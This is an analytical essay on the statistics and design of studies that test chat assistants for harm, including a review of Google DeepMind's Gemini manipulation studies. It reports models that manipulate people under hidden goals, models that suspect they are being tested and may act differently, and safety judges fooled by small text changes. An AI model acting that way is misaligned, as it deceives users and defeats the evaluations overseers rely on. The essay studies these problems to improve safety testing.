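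This is also one of Chehbouni's main objections. Researchers usually validate model judges by showing that they agree with human ratings, but those ratings may themselves be poor measures. If workers and the model both overlook errors in confident answers, their agreement will look like evidence that both are accurate. Model judges can also be given a different task from the human raters. In one widely used set of human ratings, people scored the fluency of summaries from 1 to 5 by comparing several at once. Later researchers validated model judges against those scores using different definitions of fluency, different scales and a different procedure.

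Chehbouni and colleagues collect further objections to model judges from earlier research. The judges can rate an answer higher because of its length, its position or because it came from a related model, and they can apply criteria other than the ones in their instructions. They can also be easy to fool. In one experiment, small changes to the text made a safety judge classify up to 100% of harmful answers as harmless. The position paper reports no new experiments on judges, and much of the research it cites used older models. Current judges may be harder to fool, but a developer would still need to test its own judge.

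*HumanAgencyBench* answers one of these objections fairly well, namely that o3 might have favoured OpenAI's models over the others it scored. The researchers repeated the scoring of 20 models with judges from Anthropic and Google and another from OpenAI. On every behaviour tested, the new rankings correlated with o3's at 0.91 or higher, so favouritism towards related models can't have changed the rankings much. All the judges could still share other errors, such as a bias towards confident prose.

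The developer of the advice assistant could check a model judge's ratings against doctors' ratings instead of crowd workers'. The doctors would need to read a random sample of the transcripts the judge passed as well as those it flagged, because the flagged ones alone would reveal its false alarms but none of the harmful advice it missed. No profession can give an equally clear answer about flattery or bad relationship advice, so the developer would have to state whose standard it was using.

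## From no observed harm to a claim about rates

The previous six sections gave reasons to doubt the evidence from the developer's 1,000 conversations. But even if the workers were a random sample of the assistant's users, raised real problems, talked for as long as real users do and reported every harm, the assistant could still be harmful. A rare harm may, by chance, not occur in any of the 1,000 conversations.

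### The rule of three

If each session carries a probability $p$ of harm and the sessions are independent, the chance that $n$ sessions all pass without harm is $(1-p)^n$. At a rate of 1%, 1,000 sessions would almost never pass without harm, so the developer can rule that rate out. At 0.1%, they would do so 37% of the time. By convention, researchers rule out any rate that would have produced the observed result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives satisfies

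$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 sessions, the 95% upper bound is 0.3%, or 3,000 people harmed per million who have one session each. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). For a product of that size, the developer's result would be compatible with harm to as many as 2.7 million people a week.

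Lower bounds get expensive quickly. The last column assumes $4 for a 20-minute session, Prolific's recommended rate, before the platform's fees.

| Sessions with no harm | 95% upper bound | Payments to participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | $4,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $120,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $12 million |

A developer could reasonably demand more than 95% confidence if the harm is severe. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/$n$, or 0.46% for 1,000 sessions. A single report of harm would have raised the 95% bound to nearly the same level, 0.47%.

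### Harms the study misses

If a study detects only a share $s$ of the harms that occur, zero reports put a limit on the rate of detected harm, $p\,s$. The bound on harm itself is therefore

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n\,s}$$

The developer's bound doubles to 0.6% if workers report half of all harms, and rises to 3% if they report one in ten. In the experiment on long stories described in the previous section, evaluators rejected only 35% of the model's wrong answers after RLHF. If workers caught harmful advice at that rate, the bound would be about 0.9%.

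The developer can't estimate $s$ from its own results, because a harmless assistant and a study that detects nothing both produce zero reports. It would need a separate test with known harms, which would have its own margin of error. If the developer planted 20 harmful replies and workers caught 10, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. At 27%, the bound is 1.1%.

### Repeated sessions and shared scenarios

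The developer could invite the same 1,000 people back until each has had five sessions. But someone who came to no harm in four sessions is probably less likely than a stranger to be harmed in the next one, so the fifth session adds less information than a new participant would. If $N$ is the total number of sessions, $m$ the number per person and $r$ the correlation between the outcomes of one person's sessions, the sessions are worth about

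$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

independent ones.

| Correlation $r$ | What 5,000 sessions are worth | Upper bound per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0.06% |
| 0.2 | 2,780 | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 1,670 | 0.18% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.30% |

These bounds are approximate because statisticians derived the formula to measure the precision of averages. The developer can't estimate $r$ from a study with no observed harm, because every session had the same outcome, so they have to take a value from other research or assume one. In the earlier example, where 1% of users carried all the risk and faced a 10% chance of harm per session, $r$ is about 0.1.

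The extra sessions improve only the bound on the rate of harm per session. The study still has 1,000 people, so the bound on the share of people harmed at some point in five sessions remains 0.3%. Similarly, a developer who counts eight turns in each of 1,000 sessions doesn't have 8,000 independent tests.

Shared scenarios can reduce precision even more than repeated sessions. If the developer gave its 1,000 workers 20 scenarios, 50 workers would have discussed the same headache. An assistant that handles this headache well for one worker will probably do so for most of them. With a correlation of only 0.1 within each scenario, the 1,000 sessions provide as much information as about 170 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to 1.8%. The developer would need more scenarios to regain precision, because adding workers to the same 20 would hardly help.

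### Users in crisis

An average over all users can conceal serious harm to a small group. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The two groups overlap. OpenAI's February 2026 update raised the total to 900 million weekly users but gave no new figure for either group. If the shares have stayed the same, that total includes about 1.35 million people in the first group and 630,000 in the second.

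A random sample of 1,000 users would contain nobody with signs of suicidal planning 22% of the time, and nobody with signs of psychosis or mania about half the time. A crowdsourced sample would probably contain fewer such people, for the reasons given earlier. OpenAI also counted signs in any of a user's conversations during the week, while the developer sees only one session per participant.

An assistant could harm half of the people with signs of suicidal planning and nobody else. Its overall rate of harm would be 0.075%, and a study of 1,000 random users would have a 47% chance of finding no harm. To show that the assistant harms fewer than 1% of this group, the developer would need about 300 of its members, which would mean recruiting about 200,000 random users. Weighting can't help when the sample contains nobody from the group.

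OpenAI's percentages are uncertain. The company calls them initial estimates and says it must accept false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. When real cases are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber them. For example, epocrates, a medical reference service, describes an AI classifier used to find mental health conversations in WildChat. Compared with human labels, it found 87% of the relevant conversations and correctly excluded 95% of the others. Among 100,000 conversations with 150 real cases, a classifier that accurate would catch about 130 and wrongly flag about 5,000. OpenAI's detector may be much better, but the company's post gives no error rates.

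#### Tests aimed at people in crisis

Developers can avoid the shortage by testing their assistants on conversations written to represent people in crisis. OpenAI's automated graders rated 91% of an updated GPT-5's responses as compliant with the company's standards in a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of its multi-turn scenarios on the same subjects, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 78%.

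Multiplying such scores by the prevalence figures doesn't give a usable estimate of harm. If 0.15% of 900 million users show signs of suicidal planning and the assistant falls short 9% of the time, the calculation suggests that it fails about 120,000 people a week. But OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to provoke bad responses, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. A response can also fall short of the company's standards without harming anyone.

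The research organisation Transluce ran a much larger test in August 2026, with more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users in crisis and 77 variants of AI models. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of these conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. A random sample of 1,000 users could not have shown that improvement, because it would contain too few people in crisis. But Transluce designed many of the simulated users as difficult cases, so these percentages don't estimate how often real conversations go wrong. There were also only about 650 conversations per variant, and they weren't independent tests because at most 157 different users took part in them.

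#### Searching real conversations

A developer with enough users can look for harm in its logs. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a system in which Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers researchers' questions about each one. Teams at Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 conversations. If Claude found no harm in a sample of that size and missed none, the upper bound on the rate of harm would be about 1 in 83,000.

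Claude makes mistakes when it reads the conversations. Anthropic warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even where nothing went wrong. It recommends adding an option such as "nothing notable". Rare harms can also be missing from the results, because the system protects privacy by dropping any group with too few conversations or accounts. A harm that doesn't appear in the results may therefore still have occurred.

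### Why "no significant difference" is not evidence of safety

Developers often compare a new version of an assistant with the old one and report no significant difference in harm. A significance test measures how surprising the observed difference would be if both versions were equally harmful. When harms are rare, most differences could easily arise by chance. Suppose the old version harms 0.2% of users and the new one 0.6%. In a study with 1,000 participants per version, the old version would harm about two people and the new one about six, and a standard exact test would detect the difference only about one time in six. A smaller study would miss it more often, so a developer could make "no significant difference" more likely by recruiting fewer people.

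In a non-inferiority test, the developer has to show that the new version isn't much worse. It first chooses a margin $\Delta$, the largest increase in harm it would accept. The new version passes only if the upper confidence limit for the difference is below that margin:

$$\text{upper limit of } (h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{old}}) < \Delta$$

An equivalence test also requires the lower limit to be above $-\Delta$. It suits questions where a change in either direction matters, but a reduction in harm is not a concern here.

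For example, if 10 of 1,000 participants report harm from each version, the observed difference is zero, but the one-sided 95% upper limit on the difference is 0.73 percentage points, so the new version would fail a test with a margin of 0.5 points. If both versions truly harm 1% of users, the developer needs about 4,900 participants per version for an 80% chance of passing.

The developer has to set the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, it could see the 0.73 and then choose a margin of 0.8. No formula can supply the right margin. With a million users, a margin of 0.5 percentage points would allow 5,000 more people to be harmed, and the developer has to explain why that would be acceptable.

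Poor data make a non-inferiority test easier for a developer to pass, because missed harms and random clicks both make two assistants look more alike. In an ordinary significance test, the same errors make it harder for a researcher to find a difference. If participants report only half of all harms, an upper limit of 0.5 points on reported harm corresponds to 1 point of actual harm.

The new version can also pass because the old version it is compared with was harmful. If the developer compares each version only with the one before it, ten releases in a row could each add 0.4 points of harm, for a total of 4 points. Comparing every release with the same fixed version would reveal the increase.

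### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Generating a single reply to each message is a poor way to detect a failure that happens once in 10,000 replies. With 1,000 messages and one reply to each, a developer would see no failures 90% of the time. With 1,000 replies to each message, the developer could expect about 100 failures in a million replies, without recruiting anyone else.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this idea to predict failures among far more queries than they test. They call the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. For a query with elicitation probability $p$, they calculate the score

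$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

which rises with $p$. They then take the ten highest scores in the test set and fit a straight line to them. If $Q(n)$ is the score that only one query in $n$ reaches, the line is

$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b$$

Once they have estimated $a$ and $b$, they can insert a much larger $n$ and convert the resulting score back into a probability.

In an invented example, the worst 1% of queries each have at least a 0.1% chance of producing a dangerous reply, and the worst 0.1% have at least a 1% chance. A line through these two points predicts the following:

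| Share of queries | Elicitation probability of at least | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 26% | Forecast |

A developer could test 1,000 queries once each and see no failure, yet the line predicts that a million queries will include one that fails on about a quarter of attempts.

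Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried this on Claude models with up to 100,000 AI-written queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small subsets to forecast the highest elicitation probability in larger ones. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Having fewer underestimates is an advantage for safety work, where an underestimate gives false reassurance.

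A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is imprecise, but it is far more informative than a count of zero. The method's assumptions are harder to accept for the advice assistant. The method requires test queries from the same distribution as real ones, and the researchers did not study what happens when the distributions differ. A forecast from the workers' messages would therefore describe use by many more paid workers, who might never ask about stopping insulin. The method also uses the ten worst queries to represent the extremes, so one unusual query can shift the forecast. The largest deployment in the experiments was about a thousand times the size of the test, whereas going from 1,000 sessions to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million.

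In a live conversation, the developer can generate a thousand alternative replies to a worker's fifth message, but it can't know how the worker would have responded to each one. It can therefore forecast dangerous replies more easily than the harm they would do to the person reading them.

### Whether the assistant behaves the same in use

All these calculations assume that the assistant behaves the same way in testing and in deployment. This depends partly on the set-up. Anthropic, for example, ran its suicide and self-harm tests without the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude receives on its public website, to see the model's underlying tendencies, but users get the model with those instructions. Transluce compared consumer chatbots with the versions that developers can access directly and found that the chatbots were not generally safer, apart from displaying banners with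 sources of help.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, privately considered that it might be being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. This happened most often in high-stakes scenarios, such as those about resisting shutdown.

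A model may suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour, so researchers need to measure both suspicion and behaviour. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined whether four models could tell an evaluation from real use and whether they would sabotage safety research. If an assistant is more careful when it suspects a test, 30,000 harmless test sessions put an upper limit on the rate of harm only under test conditions, and another 30,000 would not change that. Conversations with crowd workers may arouse less suspicion than automated tests because a person writes the messages. But the assistant may easily recognise the study if hundreds of workers describe the same three-day headache in wording copied from their instructions.

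## A case from practice: Google DeepMind's manipulation studies

Google DeepMind uses conversations with crowd workers to help judge whether people could misuse its Gemini models for manipulation. Its studies avoid two weaknesses of the advice assistant's test. The researchers compare randomly assigned groups and record participants' choices instead of asking them whether the conversation harmed them.

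### Why Google DeepMind tests for manipulation

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm beyond what would occur without generative AI. Google DeepMind (2026) still describes the level as exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

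Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, which warn that a model could reach one of the framework's levels before the next full assessment. If a model has reached none of these levels, the company treats the risk as acceptable and can release the model. A study with crowd workers can therefore directly influence a release decision.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act and voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Article 5 of the Act, for example, bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

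The Google DeepMind researchers use a broader definition. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, and rational persuasion as influence that offers evidence the person can weigh. In their view, a manipulation attempt wrongs its target even if it fails. They point out that a developer can observe a model's attempts before release, but not what later happens to its users. They therefore measure both how often Gemini attempts manipulation and how often people change their minds or act.

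### How the studies worked

The researchers ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, covering three subjects in three countries. The 10,101 participants came from crowdsourcing platforms: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. Each study had the same steps:

1. The participant gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. The researchers randomly assigned the participant to one of three groups of about equal size. Two groups chatted with Gemini for at least five turns, and the third turned over cards with short written arguments.
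3. The participant gave an opinion again.
4. The participant decided whether to take two actions, one of which appeared to cost or risk money.
5. After some questions about the model, the researchers revealed the deception in a video and a text, and the participant had to pass a quiz about it.

In both chat groups, Gemini had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one group, it had instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other, it had only the goal and instructions not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. The cards also favoured one side, so the studies compared a one-sided conversation with one-sided reading.

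| Subject | Opinion | First action | Action with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support for a national policy | Sign a petition | Donate some or all of a bonus to a non-profit |
| Finance | How to divide an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one | Ask to consult a financial adviser | Stake a bonus on the chosen division |
| Health | Preference between two food supplements | Ask to consult a health adviser | Give up some or all of a bonus for a trial supply |

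The policy study used real questions, such as whether American police should use live facial recognition or whether India should have a single national minimum wage. The researchers invented the non-profits, funds and supplements. American participants believed they could give away up to $3 in the policy study. In the finance study, they believed that a replay of past market data could double, preserve or halve the $1 they staked, but no replay took place.

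The researchers counted two kinds of belief change. Participants who started on the opposite side from Gemini's goal could "flip" by crossing the midpoint of the scale. The others could "strengthen" their belief by moving further towards the goal. Moves from 49 to 51 and from 5 to 95 both count as flips, so the flip rate measures how many people changed sides but not how far they moved, although the framework's level requires substantial changes.

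To compare a chat group with the card group, the researchers calculated an odds ratio. If $p$ is the share of the chat group with a given outcome and $p_0$ is the share of the card group, the ratio is

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

A ratio of 1 means the conversation worked no better than the cards. The ratio depends heavily on how persuasive the cards are. Suppose Gemini changes the minds of 40% of a chat group. If 20% of the card group also change their minds, the ratio is 2.7, but if 35% do, it is only 1.2.

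### Results by subject

Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health. The table combines the three countries and shows which differences were statistically significant.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | Both chat groups above the cards | Both above the cards, and highest with manipulative instructions | Below the cards when Gemini had only the goal |
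| Flipped belief | Both above the cards | Both above the cards | Highest with manipulative instructions |
| First action | Both above the cards | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Action with money | No significant difference | Both above the cards | No significant difference |

Finance was the only domain in which the conversations made people more willing to commit money. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that chatting may have helped participants engage more deeply with the funds' technical details than cards could. If so, part of the effect was learning rather than manipulation. Staking the bonus could also be sensible, since a dollar would become $1.17 on average if doubling, keeping and halving it were equally likely.

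The studies can't separate honest persuasion from manipulation, because they count every change of mind, whatever caused it. The researchers acknowledge this by naming the measure "persuasive efficacy". In the policy domain, the model instructed not to deceive anyone did about as well as the one instructed to manipulate, so good arguments may explain much of the manipulative model's success.

The weak result in health is also hard to interpret. Participants found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects, perhaps because of its safety training. But the health cards were also unusually persuasive, and Gemini might have looked more dangerous on health if they had been less so. The researchers had presented them as reviews from a focus group, while the finance cards summarised analysts' views and the policy cards search results.

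### Manipulative tactics and their success

To measure how often Gemini used manipulative tactics, the researchers looked for eight of them, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and maligning other groups. They used a model to check every reply in the policy conversations. They had checked its judgments against labels from crowd workers and experts, but only for policy conversations, so they have no rates for finance or health.

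Gemini used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of replies when instructed to, and in 8.8% when given only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. Both rates were higher in conversations with simulated users, so a fully automated test would have overstated how often Gemini used these tactics with people.

Using the tactics more than three times as often did not make Gemini significantly more successful in the policy domain. Across individual conversations, appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less belief change, while maligning others and casting doubt on the participant's environment were associated with more. No tactic was significantly associated with what participants did afterwards.

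These correlations don't establish which tactics work, because Gemini chose when to use them. If it appealed to fear mostly when participants were already resisting, those appeals would correlate with failure even if they helped slightly. Still, the results give developers good reason to measure tactics and success separately, since a fall in the number of manipulative replies would not show that a model had become less able to change people's minds.

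### Differences between countries

The researchers compared India with Britain and with the United States on four outcomes in each of three subjects, and found significant differences in 22 of the 24 comparisons. Britain and the United States were more alike. The researchers reported no significant difference in 9 of 14 comparisons, although four outcomes in three subjects should give 12. In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were more likely to take the actions but less likely to strengthen their beliefs.

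This doesn't mean that Gemini manipulates Indians more easily, because the tests compared how often each outcome occurred in each country, not how much more often it occurred with Gemini than with the cards. Indian participants may be more willing to sign petitions, no matter who argues for them. The policies and the size of the bonuses also differed between countries. The comparisons do show that a British or American study is a poor basis for predicting how people in India will respond.

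### What the Gemini 3 Pro report concluded

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) drew its evidence on persuasion from 610 people in Britain, recruited through Prolific. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them and could use manipulative tactics, and 189 saw cards instead. The actions measured were signing a petition and donating money. The nine studies, announced about four months later, expanded on the report's methods and results. Their 10,101 participants were not the basis for the decision to release Gemini 3 Pro.

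The report concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical capability level for manipulation. Google DeepMind gave three findings in support:

- Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour significantly more than the cards did on most measures.
- It was not significantly more effective than the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it used manipulative tactics more often.
- Its results "did not near alert thresholds".

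The third finding matters most for the conclusion, but outsiders can't check it because the report doesn't state what result would have triggered an alert.

The second finding is weak evidence that the new model is no more dangerous, for the reasons given in the previous section. Even if 421 people talked to each model and the older one succeeded with 30% of them, the study would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting a rise to 35%. The rate would have had to rise to about 39% for an 80% chance of detection. The study was even less able to detect a difference in flipped beliefs, because only people who started on the opposite side could flip.

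The nine later studies also cast doubt on how widely the report's evidence applies. For the report, the company had tested people only in Britain and apparently on only one subject, public policy. It later found that Gemini was more effective in finance and that results in India differed from those in Britain on nearly every outcome. The report's conclusion may still be right, since the finance results might also fall far below the threshold, but the test of 610 British participants could not have established that.

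A model's ability to persuade ordinary participants is also different from its willingness to serve a harmful cause. The report describes an outside test of about 75,000 prompts, with an emphasis on malicious use, that found few overtly harmful replies on subjects such as extremism. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate test, which included radicalisation, in which Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade, without any tricks to get round its safeguards. The report gives too little detail about its prompts to explain the difference. Neither test measured whether the arguments would convince anyone.

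Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 15 pages to manipulation, up from about three for Gemini 3 Pro. But the framework doesn't require a new study with human participants for each model. Its alert thresholds may draw on evaluation results, expert assessments and other information. Anyone who relies on a finding that a later model has not reached the level should therefore check whether participants talked to that model or only to an earlier one.

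### How far the evidence supports the conclusion

The studies have good internal validity because they randomly assigned participants to chat with the model or read cards. The groups should therefore have been similar in education, experience with AI and attentiveness. Careless and AI-assisted answers would mostly shrink the differences between the groups. This would make the model look less persuasive than it is, which favours the developer.

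Unlike the advice assistant's developer, the researchers did not need participants to recognise that something had harmed them. A donation or a staked bonus is evidence of influence even if the participant noticed nothing. But influence is not always harmful, since someone whom Gemini talks out of a risky fund may be better off.

In the policy studies, participants could not leave the browser window, which prevented them from discovering that the non-profits didn't exist. The rule also made it harder to get answers from another chatbot, although a phone would still have worked. But real users can look up what an assistant tells them, and the rule took away that defence. Gemini may therefore have been more persuasive in these studies than in ordinary use.

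The invented funds and supplements could also have made people easier to persuade, because nobody had experience with them or knew anyone who recommended them. But people with real savings at risk may be frightened, which could make them easier to manipulate. An experiment with a bonus of a few dollars can't show which effect is larger.

Participants gave their final opinion immediately after one conversation, and then learned about the deception. Researchers have an ethical duty to tell them, but then can't find out whether the new opinions would have lasted. The framework's level covers influence throughout a person's interactions with a model, which could continue for months.

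Including India made the sample broader than in most earlier persuasion studies, but the researchers did not study vulnerable groups, such as people who make financial decisions during a manic episode.

Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They write that an online study is necessarily removed from real settings, and that causing participants real harm would be indefensible. They also say they did not test voice and video, manipulation of whole groups, highly personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people, the use of AI to write propaganda for others to spread, or subjects such as mental health, companionship and romance. The company's announcement is less consistent. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) calls the method a validated toolkit for measuring manipulation "in the real world", then notes that behaviour in the study does not necessarily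 predict behaviour outside it.

The researchers' list omits a problem with using such studies to rule out a dangerous capability. A capability level concerns what a model could do in the hands of someone determined to misuse it, but the studies tested only two sets of instructions. A fraudster could try hundreds, keep the ones that worked, and tailor them to each victim. Google DeepMind recognises in its framework that others may put far more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than the company puts into assessing the risk. The measured effects therefore show that Gemini can be at least this persuasive under these conditions, but showing that it falls short of the level requires an estimate of the most it could do.

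## Designs that could support a safety claim

It is better to write the safety claim before running the study. The developer of the advice assistant ran a study first and only then asked what it proved. A behavioural safety claim has four parts, and each determines part of the study.

| Part of the claim | What it determines |
|---|---|
| The harm | What to measure, and who judges it |
| The users | Whom to recruit, and which problems they bring |
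| The period of use | How many sessions to hold, and when to follow up |
| The largest tolerable rate | The margin, and therefore the number of participants |

### From the claim to the study

If the harm is that people stop taking a prescribed drug because of bad advice, doctors have to judge the advice, and researchers have to contact participants later to find out whether they stopped. Ratings are still worth collecting because they help predict whether people will keep using the assistant, but they can't be the main outcome. Google DeepMind's manipulation studies recorded choices such as donations, although people made them minutes after the conversation rather than weeks later.

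If a safety claim is about people who ask chatbots for personal advice, the study should recruit people who already do this and have them discuss a problem of their own. This is feasible online, since the 800 people in the sycophancy experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues discussed real conflicts from their lives.

High-risk groups are harder to include. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and Liu, 2025) used hypothetical scenarios and screened out people at risk before exposing anyone to a manipulative agent. That was the right precaution, but a developer who does the same can't extend its safety claim to the people it screened out. A study that included people with depression, for example, would need a clinician who can read the conversations and step in, a rule for stopping the study, and probably a partnership with a clinic that already treats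 the participants.

Platforms can also vet workers by their record over many studies, as Sehgal and colleagues recommend. In their data, leaving out the 5% of workers with the most AI-assisted submissions would have cut the share of such submissions from 1% to 0.4%. Vetting only helps if the platform can identify these workers in advance. It matters more for a study that lasts weeks, because longer tasks were more likely to involve AI assistance.

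The length of the trial depends on the period of use that the safety claim covers. Kirk and colleagues kept most of their participants for four weeks of daily conversations, so a month-long trial is realistic. A developer who tests a month of use and makes a claim about a year is assuming that the other eleven months are similar.

Researchers should preregister the study, which means publishing the outcome, margin, exclusions and analysis before they collect data. Otherwise they can choose the rules that give the best result. Researchers differ in how they handle AI-written answers, for example. Of the 44 in a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues who had noticed such answers, 57% excluded them and 14% kept them without special treatment. A public register would also let readers see whether the developer had tested ten versions and reported only one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized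 Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adds that researchers should fix the model version, since an update during the study would mix the results of two assistants.

### Positive controls

A positive control is an assistant known to misbehave, which researchers include to check whether their study can detect harm. If the control's users seem no worse off than other participants, a good result for the assistant under test is not evidence of safety, because the study would probably have missed harm from that assistant too.

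Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. This ability matters most in non-inferiority trials, because careless data make a new drug look like the old one and help it pass, as they would a new assistant. A draft of the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that even unsystematic flaws can have this effect, and that doubts about assay sensitivity can make a non-inferiority comparison impossible to interpret.

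Antidepressants that work, for example, often fail to beat a placebo even in well-run trials. If a new antidepressant does as well as an old one, both may have worked, or the trial may have been unable to detect a difference. Adding a third group on placebo can settle this, because if the old drug beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect a difference.

Heart safety studies are an even closer parallel. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, the time the heart's main chambers take to contract and recover, which can cause dangerous rhythms. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *TQT Study Assay Sensitivity*, international guidelines require these studies to include a positive control and be able to detect an average increase of about 5 milliseconds. Researchers usually choose the antibiotic moxifloxacin, which lengthens the interval by about 10 milliseconds or more, an effect small enough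 to make the test demanding. In a study of AI assistants, one that insults its users would be a poor positive control, because the study could easily detect the insults and still miss subtle flattery.

In a chat study, researchers can randomly assign people to the assistant under test, the positive control or a comparison group without an assistant. They then interpret the results from all three groups together.

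| Assistant under test | Positive control | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Harm below the margin | Harm detected | The result supports the claim |
| Harm below the margin | No harm detected | None, because the study may be insensitive |
| Harm may exceed the margin | Harm detected | The developer has not shown that the assistant is safe |

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a credible null result. The researchers had 1,500 British adults from Prolific talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Some participants saw a label saying that it was an AI, some also saw its instructions to persuade them, and the rest saw neither. The researchers preregistered that they would treat any effect of the label smaller than 3.7 points on a 100-point scale as practically zero. The estimated effect was 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from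 −1.97 to 2.08. Disclosing the instructions reduced persuasion by almost 7 points, which shows that the study could detect an effect on persuasion.

#### Planting individual failures

Researchers can also plant failures in otherwise normal conversations and count how many participants notice. This would help interpret HUMAINE, where participants declared a tie on safety in 65% of comparisons. Suppose the researchers had added a model that gave unsafe advice in every conversation, and participants had still declared a tie on safety in 60% of its comparisons. Participants would then have noticed the unsafe advice 40% of the time. If they noticed real differences between the other models at the same rate, the 35% of ordinary comparisons without a tie would mean that the models differed in safety in about 88% of comparisons (0.35 / 0.40).

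Planted failures also allow researchers to correct a reported rate of harm. In the first section's formula, $s$ is the chance that a harmed participant reports harm and $f$ the chance that an unharmed one does. Solving it for the true rate gives

$$h = \frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

If participants catch half of the planted failures and raise false alarms 1% of the time, a reported failure rate of 3% implies a true rate of about 4.1%. False alarms need measuring too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a preregistered study with scripted manipulative turns in live conversations. Participants without a warning system missed 1.23 of these turns on average and raised 4.83 false alarms. The correction depends on how realistic the planted failures are. If they are easier to spot than the assistant's real ones, the measured catch rate will be too high and the corrected failure rate too low.

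Model judges need the same test. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested a judge based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by telling the chatbot Grok-4 to write replies with either very low or very high levels of 13 mental health risks, then measuring how well the judge separated them. This is a sensible minimum, but a judge that can separate these extremes may still confuse intermediate levels, such as a 4 and a 6 out of 10.

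### The ethics of using a harmful assistant

A positive control is useful only if it can do harm, so taking part may leave some participants worse off. Placebos raise a similar problem in drug trials. The European Medicines Agency considers a trial with the new drug, the old drug and a placebo scientifically ideal but often hard to justify, because some patients go without a treatment that works. Such a trial may be acceptable if the disease is brief or progresses slowly, the time on placebo causes no lasting harm, and patients can switch to a real treatment later.

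For an assistant, this means the harm should be mild and reversible, the exposure short, and the correction quick. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) likewise asks researchers to avoid tests of manipulation that could cause users long-term harm. These restrictions make tests less realistic, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names ethical concerns as one reason manipulation is hard to evaluate in realistic settings.

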